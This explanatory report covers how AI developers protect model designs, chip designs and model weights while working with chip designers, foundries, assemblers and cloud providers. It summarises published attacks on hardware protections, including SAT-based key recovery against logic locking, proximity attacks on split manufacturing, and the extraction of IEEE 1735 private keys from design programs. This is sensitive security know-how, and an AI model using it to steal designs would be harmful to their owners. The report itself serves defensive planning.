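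Sharing real code with random weights protects the trained weights completely. If Mistral's early customer had received such a copy, its employee could have leaked the design but not a working model. The copy would have been useless to that customer, which wanted to try the model, but it would be useful to a chip designer that only wants to measure speed. However, the code may contain tens of thousands of lines of the developer's best ideas, which random weights don't hide. Van Ertvelde's *Workload Generation for Microprocessor Performance Evaluation* proposes "code mutation", which rewrites a program to hide proprietary information while preserving how it behaves on a processor. A transformer's structure is harder to hide this way because it largely determines the performance.

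A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. The developer can take an important kernel out of the model and ask the supplier to make it faster, but the kernel may behave differently on its own. Sridharan and colleagues replayed only the communication of a 43-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. Nine of the ten largest operations achieved between 1% and 29% more bandwidth than in the original run, while the tenth achieved 22% less. Sridharan and colleagues say the replay was generally faster because no calculations were competing for memory.

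Another experiment ran two kinds of traffic through a real network of four switches. Each kind ran steadily on its own. When the two alternated, the large data flows triggered the network's congestion control, which then slowed many of the small flows. A supplier that tested the two operations separately would have missed this slowdown, so isolated kernels are better for improving a known operation than for designing a whole system.

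### Recorded traces and their accuracy

An execution trace records each operation, the size and number format of its inputs, and the operations that must finish before it. The supplier can replay a trace on existing chips or feed it into a simulator of a chip that doesn't exist yet. Meta and Georgia Tech began developing a common trace format called Chakra in 2023. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, then adopted it, and more than 40 organisations now take part.

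A Chakra trace leaves out the weights, training data and source code, but it can contain every size and communication group in the calculations above. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that a trace taken before the developer adapts a model to particular hardware closely resembles the model. MLCommons' *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in claiming that a software company can share a trace with a hardware vendor without either having to exchange proprietary information.

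Removing names from a trace doesn't hide the model's structure. If a developer changes "attention layer 41" to "operation 7306", the supplier can still find the number of layers by counting the repeated patterns. A developer would be unwise to send a complete trace of an unreleased model without a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), although Liu and Mihailescu (2025), of the test-equipment company Keysight, presented easier sharing "with/without NDA" as a benefit of Chakra. The developer should give the trace the same harm rating as the model's specification.

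The best error figures for replayed traces come from Mystique. On a single GPU, the replay took 14.1 milliseconds instead of 14.9 for a simple test model, and 70.7 instead of 64.4 for an image-recognition model. Liang and colleagues reported errors between 2.5% and 9.8% for four models. These figures exclude operations that Mystique couldn't replay, which made a large difference for Meta's speech-recognition model. Its replay took 229 milliseconds and the same operations took 239 in the original run, but the full model took 316. A chip designer that relied on this replay would have underestimated the full time by about 28%.

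The missing operations were mainly custom ones, which programmers had written themselves instead of using PyTorch's standard library. Mystique could replay them if the developer supplied their code. But custom operations are also the most likely to contain an algorithmic insight, so supplying their code can reveal the information that sharing a trace was meant to protect. As a compromise, the developer could replace each custom operation with a standard one that takes about as long and uses about as much memory. Liang and colleagues proposed something similar, but in 2023 Mystique still used unmodified traces.

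The method also worked on a larger system. When Liang and colleagues replayed a recommendation model on 64 GPUs, each step took 113.1 milliseconds instead of 102.5, an error of about 10%. They could reproduce the original step time with only two GPUs by adding an artificial delay to the communication. A developer could do the same to give a supplier a small test without revealing the size of its training cluster, though someone would first have to find the right delay.

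Intel, Nvidia and AMD have all used Mystique in their work with Meta. Sridharan and colleagues report that a Chakra replay helped one vendor find communication operations that could run in parallel, which doubled their performance. These examples are good evidence that traces are useful, but they don't show that a supplier needs a complete trace.

A developer can often send only part of a trace. Mystique can replay a selected section, and the layers in a transformer are usually similar, so one layer may be enough to study most of the arithmetic. A trace of one standard layer of width 8,192 reveals that the layer has about 805 million parameters, but not whether the model has 40 layers or 120. The developer also has to withhold the exact total size of the model's weights in memory, because a supplier could divide it by the size of one layer to work out the number of layers.

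### Synthetic programs, benchmarks and ranges

A synthetic program hides more because it doesn't repeat the original operations. *Performance Cloning* (Joshi, Eeckhout and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea for embedded processors, the small computers inside products such as cars and appliances. The owner of a program measures features such as its mix of instructions and pattern of memory use. A generator then writes a new program with similar statistics, and this program puts a similar load on the processor but computes nothing useful.

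The owner can do the measuring itself. R&D World's *Performance Cloning Techniques boost Computer Chip Memory Systems Design* (2015) describes an arrangement in which the chip manufacturer gives its client profiling software to run on the client's own program, so the manufacturer doesn't need the original. Short synthetic programs can also save time. Intel (2020) complained that long benchmarks made each set of tuning runs take days, and wanted runs that finished in minutes.

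But a synthetic program reproduces only what somebody measured. If a chip slows down when two kinds of traffic meet, a program built from separate statistics for each kind won't reproduce the slowdown. *TraceSynth* (2026), which uses a generative AI model to produce artificial records of operating-system activity, has a similar weakness. The model had the correct next event among its top predictions more than 96% of the time, but it did poorly on rare events. The 96% figure measures how plausible the records are, not how accurately they predict a chip's speed.

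A generative model doesn't automatically hide its source either. A generator trained on very few traces might reproduce one almost exactly. Meta (2023) planned to add an obfuscation step to its own trace generator. Before releasing a synthetic trace, the developer should ask an engineer who hasn't seen the original to estimate the model's size from it. If the estimate is within 10%, the synthetic trace hides the model's size little better than the original does.

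The same approach can help with suppliers that don't design chips. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) presents a way to generate artificial records of a data centre's power use. The data centre's operator runs the software and shares the results with an electricity company, but keeps its real traffic records private. The building operator in the invented order could receive similar artificial records to learn about sudden swings in power use.

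Developers can use public benchmarks to show suppliers a relevant workload while disclosing almost nothing. The current MLPerf suite includes DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that writes long answers, according to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025). A developer could ask the supplier to make this model run quickly without mentioning its own. A public benchmark may also be enough for an assembler that only needs to heat up a rack and find faulty parts.

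Chip designers are right to be wary of relying on public tests alone. Sridharan and colleagues note that MLPerf changes more slowly than AI models, and that suppliers can optimise too closely for it. *Cloning the Unshareable* (Andrade, Acimovic and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that the programs in SPEC, a standard set of tests for ordinary processors, look very different from those in data centres.

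As a middle option, government laboratories that buy supercomputers write simplified public programs, called proxy applications, that represent their own work. *Preparing for the Future* (2022) lists 14 from the US Exascale Computing Project and eight that Japan's RIKEN institute assembled for the Fugaku supercomputer. A frontier developer could publish similar programs, but a program that only one developer uses would reveal more about that developer's plans than one that several developers write together.

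Ranges are useful at the start of a project, when the designer is deciding how large the chip's main parts should be. Suppose the developer replaces 80 layers of width 8,192 with a range of 60 to 100 layers and widths from 6,144 to 12,288. The formula above then gives between 27 billion and 181 billion parameters. This uncertainty helps conceal the model's size, but a system built for the largest model in that range needs almost three times as much memory for the weights as the real model.

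The real value shouldn't always be in the middle of the range, or the supplier can find it by taking the average. The developer also has to check all the ranges together, because a broad range of widths hides very little if the specification gives the exact memory traffic and response time elsewhere.

### Bringing the supplier's engineers inside

Sometimes no substitute reproduces a problem, and the supplier's engineers have to see the real workload. The developer can then invite them to work on its computers instead of sending them the code. The engineers can run a profiler, change a setting and see the effect, while the developer controls which files leave. At the end, they might take away a description of a fault and a ten-line program that reproduces it.

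This removes the need to build an accurate proxy, and it leaves fewer copies on the supplier's network for a ransomware gang to steal. It doesn't stop engineers from remembering what they saw. The developer should therefore show visiting engineers only the part of the model that has the problem and ask the supplier to keep them off rival projects for a while afterwards.

For the most sensitive work, the visits should probably take place on the developer's premises, in a supervised room without phones. Remote access would be cheaper, but it made the TSMC leak much easier. Visitors shouldn't have administrator accounts or access to the internal chat system. They rarely need the trained weights, because random weights are enough to diagnose most faults that affect speed.

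Visiting engineers are most useful once there is a working chip to test. Early in the design, the supplier needs its own simulators, and it may refuse to install them on a customer's computers because they contain its unreleased chip design and the customer might also be working with a rival chip designer. Traces became popular partly because they don't require either side to share its programs.

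If the supplier shares a simulator, the developer can run the real workload through it and return only the results. ASTRA-sim, an open-source simulator that accepts Chakra traces, already allows a simple version of this. Sridharan and colleagues used it to test Mixtral on eight simulated GPUs with network speeds from 75 to 900 gigabytes per second. As the network got faster, communication time eventually stopped falling because the delay before each message mattered more than the speed of the connection. A developer could tell its network supplier the speed at which this happened without sending the trace.

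*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) distinguishes between traces that people replay as workloads and traces that they analyse as evidence about the original run. The developer can often do the analysis itself. For example, if a supplier wants to know whether a faster connection would help, the developer can send the answer without sharing the trace.

### Whether proxies miss future models

The most serious practical objection to proxies is that those recorded today describe models that will be obsolete by the time the chip is in use. A chip takes months to go from specification to finished product, and then has to remain useful for years. Meta also warned that a few chosen traces might not represent all of a company's work and could lead engineers to optimise for the wrong programs.

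A chip designer with traces only from conventional language models would have seen no all-to-all exchanges, which mixture-of-experts models use, and might have built a network that handled them badly. Wider ranges for the number of layers wouldn't have helped, because the designer needed to be told that models with a different kind of communication might be coming.

But the objection applies equally to the developer's real code and weights, which also belong to a current model. Sending them would make the test more accurate for that model but no better as a guide to the next one. The designer needs forecasts, which a developer can give without sending code or weights.

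Engineers can also generate traces for models that nobody has built. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) introduces STAGE, a system that builds workloads from a symbolic description of a model instead of a recording. Sridharan and colleagues say it can cover large and hypothetical models. They used an artificial trace of a mixture-of-experts model in their own network experiment, which revealed the harmful mixture of traffic, and so found a fault in real equipment without any developer's private code.

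Requesting a synthetic trace can expose a developer's plans, because the developer has to describe its planned model to the generator. It should run the generator itself and produce traces for several plausible models, including some it doesn't intend to build. The supplier can then design a chip that handles all of them reasonably well, though supporting the extra models may make the chip larger or slower.

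General-purpose hardware is another way to prepare for uncertainty. Jalapeño runs several open models well, so a custom chip doesn't have to depend on the exact design of one private model. But this is only one example, and good performance on current open models doesn't prove the chip will suit whatever OpenAI builds in three years.

The developer can also update its forecasts while the chip is being designed. Each update improves the design but reveals something about where the developer's research is heading. If the first set of traces has no mixture-of-experts models, the second has one and the third has nothing else, the designer will notice the shift. To limit this, the developer can ask the designer which decisions are still open, answer only the questions that affect them, and stop sending forecasts once the design is final.

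## Protecting a chip design through design, manufacture and assembly

Once a developer and its chip partner have settled a chip's main features, the developer can share much less information about its models. The chip design is now the secret to protect, but suppliers need it to build the chip. A rival that obtained the design could copy its best parts or work out what the developer expects future models to need. However, the design exists in several forms, some much harder to read than others, and only a few firms need the most readable ones.

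### From specification to rack drawings

The chip partner's engineers turn the specification into hardware code, which describes the circuit in something like a programming language. One line might add two numbers and store the result. A program called a synthesizer then converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A logic gate is a circuit that computes one function, such as giving a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Other programs choose a place for every gate and a route for every wire, and write the result to a layout file for the foundry.

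| Form | Who usually holds it | What a skilled reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developer and chip partner | What the chip is for and, indirectly, what the models look like |
| Hardware code | Chip partner and often the developer; vendors hold the code for their own blocks | How every part works, with names and comments |
| Netlist | Chip partner and any contractor that arranges the circuits | How every part works, after a lot of analysis |
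| Layout file | Chip partner and foundry | The same as from the netlist, plus the size and position of every part |
| Masks | Foundry or a separate mask maker | One layer from each mask; the whole layout from a full set |
| Test patterns | Chip partner and whoever tests the chips | Expected outputs and possibly debugging modes |
| Board and rack drawings | Server assembler | Power, cooling, connections and how many chips work together |

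*How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021) points out that a layout still contains all the information about a circuit, because it represents the same gates and connections in another way. Recovering the circuit's function from the layout takes considerable effort and specialised skill, but the paper argues that a motivated adversary will always succeed.

Much of an accelerator consists of identical arithmetic units and memory blocks, so someone with the layout could count them and estimate the chip's speed and memory. The control logic, which decides what each unit does and when, would take far longer to understand. A thief who wanted the design quickly would therefore prefer the hardware code, and a developer with a limited security budget should spend more of it on the few places that hold that code.

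### Why the foundry gets the whole layout

A foundry prints a chip one layer at a time, using light and a set of masks that carry the patterns. The light blurs patterns this small, so the foundry has to distort the shapes on each mask to get the right shapes on the wafer. The right distortion for a shape depends on its neighbours. The foundry also checks the layout for wires that are too thin or too close together. It can't do either job on a layout with sensitive parts missing. Encryption protects the file on its way to the foundry, but the machine that makes the masks needs the unencrypted shapes.

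The foundry's copy of the design may be more complete than the chip partner's. The owner of a circuit block can give the chip partner only the block's outline and connection points, and the foundry then inserts the real layout. TSMC calls this step "IP merge", and its *Information Security* lists the step among the activities that its security certificate covers.

TSMC offers masks, wafers and advanced packaging together, according to its 2025 annual report. A customer that buys all three from TSMC has to trust fewer firms with its design, but it depends heavily on one that many of its competitors also depend on. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and it makes the custom AI chips for the five largest cloud and internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

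### Encrypted circuit blocks

Companies that license circuit blocks to chip designers don't want their customers to read the code. The IEEE 1735 standard lets them encrypt it. The block's owner encrypts the code with a random key, then encrypts a copy of that key for each design program that customers might use. Each program contains a private key that decrypts its copy, so an engineer can simulate the block and build it into a chip without seeing the code.

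All the major vendors of design software support the standard, so it is easy to adopt. But the CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (November 2017) warned of seven weaknesses, the worst of which let an attacker recover an entire block. The standard didn't require design programs to check whether anyone had altered the encrypted code, so an attacker could change the code slightly, load it into a program, and learn something about the hidden text from the error messages. None of the 15 companies on CERT's list had sent it a statement by 9 November, though CERT had notified most of them only six days earlier.

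Chhotaray and colleagues recommended a stronger kind of encryption, which would have stopped these attacks. Speith and colleagues then showed that it wouldn't be enough, because the private key sits inside a program on the engineer's own computer. The standard also recommended using the same key in every copy of a program. Speith's team recovered all 13 private keys from design programs by six vendors. Intel's and Cadence's took about an hour each, Lattice's three hours, Siemens' three days, Microsemi's a week and Xilinx's two weeks. A master's student, a PhD student and an experienced cryptographer did this work, so a chip company's competitor would have the resources to do it too. Most encrypted blocks work with several vendors' programs, so breaking the weakest of those programs is enough to expose the block.

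After the 2017 findings, IEEE asked the owners and users of circuit blocks to secure their supply chains and sign agreements. IEEE (2023) later replaced the standard with a new version, whose public summary covers encryption, usage rights and licence checks but mentions neither set of flaws. A new version could correct the encryption mistakes, but it couldn't easily stop whoever controls the computer from reading a block in memory, because a design program has to decrypt the block to work on it.

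Speith and colleagues note that most protected blocks implement well-known interfaces or algorithms that give their owners little advantage, so the loss from exposing them may be small. A developer's own arithmetic circuit could be much more valuable, so the developer shouldn't rely on IEEE 1735 to hide it from the chip partner.

A remote design environment offers better protection because the code never reaches the partner's computers. The developer runs the design programs on its own servers, and the partner's engineers see only a picture of the screen. For the most sensitive blocks, the engineers can work in the same kind of supervised, phone-free room as visitors who study a workload. If a chip partner refuses to put its circuit libraries on a customer's servers, a third company could host the environment, though it would hold secrets from both sides.

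Speith and colleagues see two limits to this approach. Some military and infrastructure projects must do their design work on computers with no network connection, and engineers usually receive a layout eventually, which somebody can analyse. A developer could avoid the second problem by sending the finished layout directly to the foundry, but the partner would then find it harder to help when the first chips don't work.

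### Two design partners instead of one

A developer can also divide the design between two partners. Google works with both Broadcom and MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips. Jacobs's *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet on AI* reports that MediaTek helped design the input/output modules, which move data between the processor and the parts around it, for Google's seventh-generation TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* says Broadcom's exclusive role ended slightly later, with the eighth generation, for which Google introduced separate chips for training and inference.

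Google's list of partners is still growing. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* reported that Google was in talks with the American chip designer Marvell about two more chips, and *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reported that the tenth generation would involve several vendors. Google seems to be doing this to save money, since The Decoder reported that it wanted to depend less on Broadcom, which charges a high fee for each TPU. Google's example therefore shows that a company can divide this work, but not that dividing it keeps secrets.

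How much secrecy a developer gains from using two design partners depends on how it divides the work. A partner that designs only the input/output modules needs to know how fast data must move, but not how the arithmetic units work. However, this split hides very little from the partner that designs the rest of the chip. Giving each partner a whole chip would hide more. If one designs only the training chip and the other only the inference chip, neither gets full information about how the developer trains and runs its models. Both would still learn about anything the chips share, such as number formats and networking.

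A second partner also gives thieves a second target, so by the earlier arithmetic, dividing the design helps only if losing one part does less than half the harm of losing both. The developer also has to tell each partner something about the other's part so that the two fit together. And because a partner often owns some of the circuits it designs, the developer can't always move a block from one partner to the other.

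Developers have few design partners to choose from, since Broadcom and Marvell together have about 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom already serves several rival developers, and Jacobs reports that MediaTek is seeking business from one of them, Meta. A developer that leaves a partner because it also serves a rival may well find that the next partner serves the same rival. TSMC makes both of Google's eighth-generation chips, so it sees both designs regardless of who helped design them.

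Details of Google's future chips seem to circulate before release. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Dips Premarket After Breakout Week*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has claimed that MediaTek is the only development partner for a ninth-generation chip code-named Triggerfish. Kuo also said that the chip would have two to three times as much on-chip memory as an earlier version, and that production of one to two million units would start in late 2027. These claims are unconfirmed, but if they are right, competitors learned long before the chip existed how Google expects to run its models, without seeing any hardware code. Memory makers, packaging firms and the foundry all have to know some of these figures in advance, so the figures could have come from a source other than the design partner.

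### Locking a chip until its owner loads a key

Logic locking prevents a foundry that has the complete layout from producing a working chip without a secret key. The designer adds gates whose behaviour depends on the key, which is loaded into each chip after manufacture. A chip with the wrong key produces wrong outputs, so the foundry can't sell extra working copies. The foundry also can't be sure what the locked circuits do.

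In a simple case, the designer adds a gate that flips a result from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, whenever one bit of the key is 1. The foundry sees the extra gate but doesn't know whether the designer wanted the result flipped. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, far too many to try one by one. Adding 128 gates to a block of a million makes it only about 0.01% larger. The bigger drawbacks are the work of managing the keys, the delay to any urgent signal that passes through an extra gate, and the difficulty of telling a chip with a bad key from one with a manufacturing fault.

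An attack published in 2015 can find the right key without trying them all. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2024), the attacker needs the locked netlist, which a foundry can recover from the layout file, and a working chip bought on the open market. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a large set of logical constraints, finds an input for which different keys would produce different outputs. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and rules out every key that would have produced an output other than the chip's. If each test ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough for a 128-bit key. The attack has since become a standard test for new locking methods.

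Designers have responded by making each round of the calculation slower or by increasing the number of rounds. SARLock, a method from 2016, increases the number of rounds by making each wrong key cause errors for very few inputs, so that each test rules out very few keys. But a chip with the wrong key then works nearly all the time. That would be a poor defence for an AI accelerator, since a language model can usually tolerate an occasional arithmetic error.

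Other researchers have found ways to remove the protective circuits, or to defeat them without a working chip. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) cites two machine-learning attacks, DeepAttack and OMLA, that need only the locked design. Researchers are still proposing and testing new schemes, as *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) illustrates. After a decade of new schemes and attacks, a developer would be unwise to assume that any particular scheme will stay secure for the life of a chip.

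Still, if an AI developer's accelerators never leave its own data centres, an attacker can't buy one the way they could buy a phone. The attacker usually also needs access to the chip's test circuits, which can set and read its internal values. The developer could disable these circuits and then load the keys in its own building, so that neither the foundry nor the testing company ever has an unlocked chip.

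Even with perfect locking, anyone with the layout could still count the chip's memory blocks and arithmetic units. Locking is therefore better suited to preventing unauthorised copies than to stopping a competitor from learning the chip's general plan.

### Splitting the layers between two factories

Split manufacturing hides part of a chip's layout from the foundry that makes its transistors. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, then ships the unfinished wafers to a second foundry, which adds the upper wiring. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, advocated this approach to protect against malicious foundries, according to *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2020).

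The second factory must be trustworthy, because it receives the lower layers on the wafers and could examine them under a microscope. It can use older equipment if the upper wiring is coarse enough. But the two factories must align their layers precisely, and if a finished chip fails, each may blame the other. The first factory may also have to reveal details of its manufacturing process, which a company like TSMC guards at least as carefully as its customers guard their designs.

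The first factory can often guess the missing connections. Ordinary design programs place connected gates close together to keep wires short, so two unconnected wire ends near each other were probably meant to be joined. In 2013 Rajendran and colleagues used this pattern in a "proximity attack", which recovered 96% of the missing connections, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020). Their test circuits had at most about 3,500 gates. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) says the attack was much less accurate on larger designs.

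Later attacks used more clues, such as the direction an unfinished wire points, how much current a gate can supply, and the fact that designers rarely connect gates in a loop. The survey lists a 2018 machine-learning attack that its inventors tested on circuits of up to 1.29 million gates. *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports better results than earlier attacks without machine learning. A modern accelerator is far larger than any of these test circuits, with tens of billions of transistors or more. But it repeats the same units thousands of times, so an attacker who works out one unit has worked out all its copies.

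The value of a partial reconstruction depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a block has 1,000 missing connections and the attacker gets 96% of them right. A copy with the other 40 wrong would almost certainly fail, but those errors might not matter to an engineer who only wanted to understand the block. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) distinguishes the share of connections that are correct from the share of the reconstructed circuit's outputs that are wrong, and treats some published attacks as a first stage that other methods must complete.

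A designer can defend against proximity attacks by moving gates or sending wires on detours, so that nearby loose ends no longer match. The longer wires take up space, use more power and slow the chip. The less of this overhead the designer can accept, the easier the attack becomes. Design software normally shortens wires, so the designer also has to counteract that.

### Gates that look alike

Camouflaging protects a finished chip against an analyst who removes its layers one at a time, photographs them and identifies the gates by their shapes. The designer can make some gates look identical even though they compute different functions, for example by including electrical contacts that don't connect to anything. If the analyst can't tell which of three functions each of 100 gates performs, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible circuits.

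Camouflaging does not hide the design from the foundry, which has to know which contacts are real. Camouflaged gates are usually larger and slower than ordinary ones, so designers use them sparingly. The constraint-solving attack on locked chips also works on camouflaged ones. The analyst treats each ambiguous gate as part of an unknown key and uses a working chip to rule out possibilities.

If a developer uses its accelerators only in-house, the chips most likely to be reverse-engineered are stolen, faulty or worn-out ones. Destroying faulty and worn-out chips would keep them from being reverse-engineered without slowing down the chips still in use.

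### What chip companies describe doing instead

Researchers study locking, splitting and camouflaging widely, but none of them appears in TSMC's public account of how it protects customers' information. The account describes access controls, factory security, staff permissions and customer reviews. A company might still use locking, splitting or camouflaging without announcing it. Split manufacturing seems the least likely of the three for a leading AI chip, since the customer would have to persuade the foundry to hand over half-finished wafers from its newest process. By contrast, design programs support IEEE 1735 by default, so the designers of an accelerator that includes bought-in blocks could easily have used it.

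TSMC promises to protect customers' secrets as well as the customers would in their own factories. By February 2024, ten of its factories had passed an inspection by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) under ISO/IEC 15408, at the second-highest of seven levels. TSMC says these certifications cover mask preparation and manufacture, wafer production, storage, shipping and scrap, as well as stages after the wafer leaves the production line, such as testing.

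Scrapped chips need protection because a chip that fails its final test may contain the entire design apart from one small fault. Foundries can count wafers to check that none are missing. Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers, delivers 940 and has signed records that it destroyed 50. It would need to explain the other ten, which could hold about 600 accelerators, since about 60 very large chips fit on one wafer. Foundries need similar records for masks. The Chinese foundry Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Site Security Target* (2025) lists receiving masks, scrapping masks and scrapping wafers among the activities its evaluation covers.

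A security certificate doesn't guarantee that a developer's chip design is protected. TSMC describes its ISO/IEC 15408 programme as a response to customers who need high-security chips, so an AI developer should ask whether its own wafers will go through the same procedures. TSMC has held ISO 27001, a general information-security certificate, since 2008, but its engineers still showed process documents to a supplier's employee.

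Customers can check a foundry's security themselves. In 2023, TSMC answered security questionnaires from 21 customers and passed reviews by six. These are small shares of its customer base, which numbered 534 in 2025, though many of those companies presumably have designs that are unlikely to be stolen. A frontier developer should visit the foundry. It could ask to see how the foundry would trace one of the developer's wafers from the first layer to the scrap bin, and would learn more from this than from a written description.

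Samsung says it signs a non-disclosure agreement with each corporate customer and allows only authorised access to the customer's information. But unlike TSMC, it has a conflict of interest, because the division that runs its foundry also contains System LSI, which designs chips. In May 2025 the trade site Design & Reuse reported that analysts blamed this conflict, more than Samsung's manufacturing problems, for the foundry's difficulty in winning orders. It's hard for outsiders to separate the two causes, but a customer has good reason to want the foundry's staff in different buildings and on different networks from Samsung's own designers, and to ask who supervises both groups.

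The same arrangement is useful at a chip partner with several rival customers. The partner assigns each customer a separate team of engineers with its own files, and records every visit by a specialist who helps more than one team. Small groups of shared specialists are the hardest to divide, because a partner may have only a few experts in an area such as high-speed connections.

A developer should also ask which other companies work at the factory or manage systems there. BSI's list of certified activities at Samsung sites includes preparing mask data, receiving customers' data and hosting a firewall that the mask maker Toppan administers. Such a connection is a normal way to send mask files, but it means that another company's administrators manage a link inside Samsung's premises. A customer that asked only about Samsung's own staff wouldn't hear about Toppan's.

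### On the test bench and the assembly floor

After the foundry has finished the wafers, other firms may test, package and mount the chips. Packaging firms can also have their security certified. ASE's *Site Security Target Lite* (2017) summarises the security objectives of the Taiwanese company's factory in Chung-Li. The evaluation method tells inspectors what to examine but doesn't set a minimum standard, so ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) is meant to make inspections in Europe more consistent.

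Whoever tests the chips can separate good ones from bad using a list of inputs and expected outputs, without knowing which circuit each input tests. The chip partner can keep the file that links a failed test to a particular block, and diagnose unusual failures itself. This is slower, because the tester has to send the results back instead of finding the cause on the spot. After testing, the developer can have the chip's debugging functions turned off permanently, or set them to respond only to a key that it controls. Turning them off permanently is safer, but makes it much harder to diagnose a chip that fails later.

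The server assembler doesn't need the netlist or the layout. It does need the board and rack drawings, which are also sensitive, as the theft from Foxconn showed. Only staff who work on the product should be able to open them, and only on computers that can't copy them to a phone or memory stick.

The assembler should also account for every chip, because each one contains the complete design. In the invented order for 7,200 accelerators, the developer might send 7,300 chips to allow for damage and faults. At the end, 7,200 should be in racks, and the assembler should return the other 100, including the broken ones. If it returns only 97, someone has to look for the missing three.

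## Running model weights on machines that suppliers own or service

When the racks reach a data centre, the developer loads its model weights onto them. Meta and Mistral lost control of weights that they had chosen to send to outsiders, but a developer that rents machines from a cloud company could give outsiders access to its weights without sending anybody a copy.

### Who can reach the weights

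On an ordinary server, the weights are readable in main memory and on the links between chips while the model runs (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Anyone with enough control over the machine can copy them from there.

Administrators have that control through the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers. They often also manage the storage where a developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training in case something fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that these copies are portable. A developer that keeps its last 20 checkpoints has 20 copies to protect, and a thief can take one from storage without access to the accelerators.

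The people who write a server's firmware are easier to overlook. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets the operator restart the machine or replace its software remotely. Malicious firmware on this controller could run at a lower level than the developer's monitoring software. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who compromises this management layer may be able to spread across a whole cluster. It also notes that few companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage when they ask to inspect the firmware.

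Technicians can open the cabinets and have a job-related reason to do so. Electricians, cleaners and guards may also be in the room, but they have less reason to touch anything.

A thief still has to get the weights out of the data center. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists three routes: the main network, the separate network that operators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. A technician who can carry out a drive containing the weights can steal them without using any of these routes.

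### A protected start-up

Confidential computing means processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner and administrators are meant to be unable to read. Before sending any secrets there, the developer asks for attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which hardware and software are running. A protected start-up goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own computers and copies only the encrypted file to the cloud company's storage. The key stays in a key service that the developer runs itself.
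2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The accelerator starts in a protected mode of its own.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs a statement containing the fingerprint. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The key service checks the statement. It should confirm that the fingerprint matches approved software, that the firmware is current and that debugging is off. It should also confirm that the statement answers a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
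5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the weights through an encrypted connection that is meant to end inside the confidential virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

NVIDIA offers a service that does much of the checking in step 4 for its own accelerators. It compares the accelerator's report and the processor's measurements with a list of known good values. According to NVIDIA, the handshake typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers. Loading the weights takes a little longer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted link to each accelerator, so a terabyte of weights divided among eight accelerators would take at least 12.5 seconds to load.

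If the protection works, an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only encrypted data. The administrator can still see how busy the machine is, how much power it draws and how much traffic it handles.

### The chip maker and others the developer must trust

A dishonest chip maker could defeat all six steps. It designs the protected area, writes the firmware and controls the master key behind every attestation, so it could sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. A government might order it to do so, or a thief might steal the master key. Outsiders would struggle to notice the deception. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works because it is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

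A server with Nvidia accelerators usually also has an Intel or AMD processor, so the developer has to trust the processor's maker as well as Nvidia. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on the processor's protected area. The developer's own software will also leak the weights if it writes them to an ordinary disk, regardless of the hardware.

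A developer that rents a cloud company's own chips places more of its trust in a single supplier. Google designs the TPU, runs data centres full of them, employs the people who repair them and trains Gemini. Anthropic could use a signed statement from a TPU to confirm that the machine is set up as Google says. That would help against a rogue technician at Google, but it couldn't protect Anthropic from Google itself.

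### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, with protection on and then off.

| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one accelerator, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Running a model with 229 billion parameters on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
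| Running the same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Training on eight accelerators | About 10–13% |

Protection hardly slowed the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the processor and the accelerators, and between one accelerator and another. Each instruction the processor sent to an accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer, which is why standard software did so badly. In one test, each step needed about 180 instructions, and protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions kept the increase under 4%.

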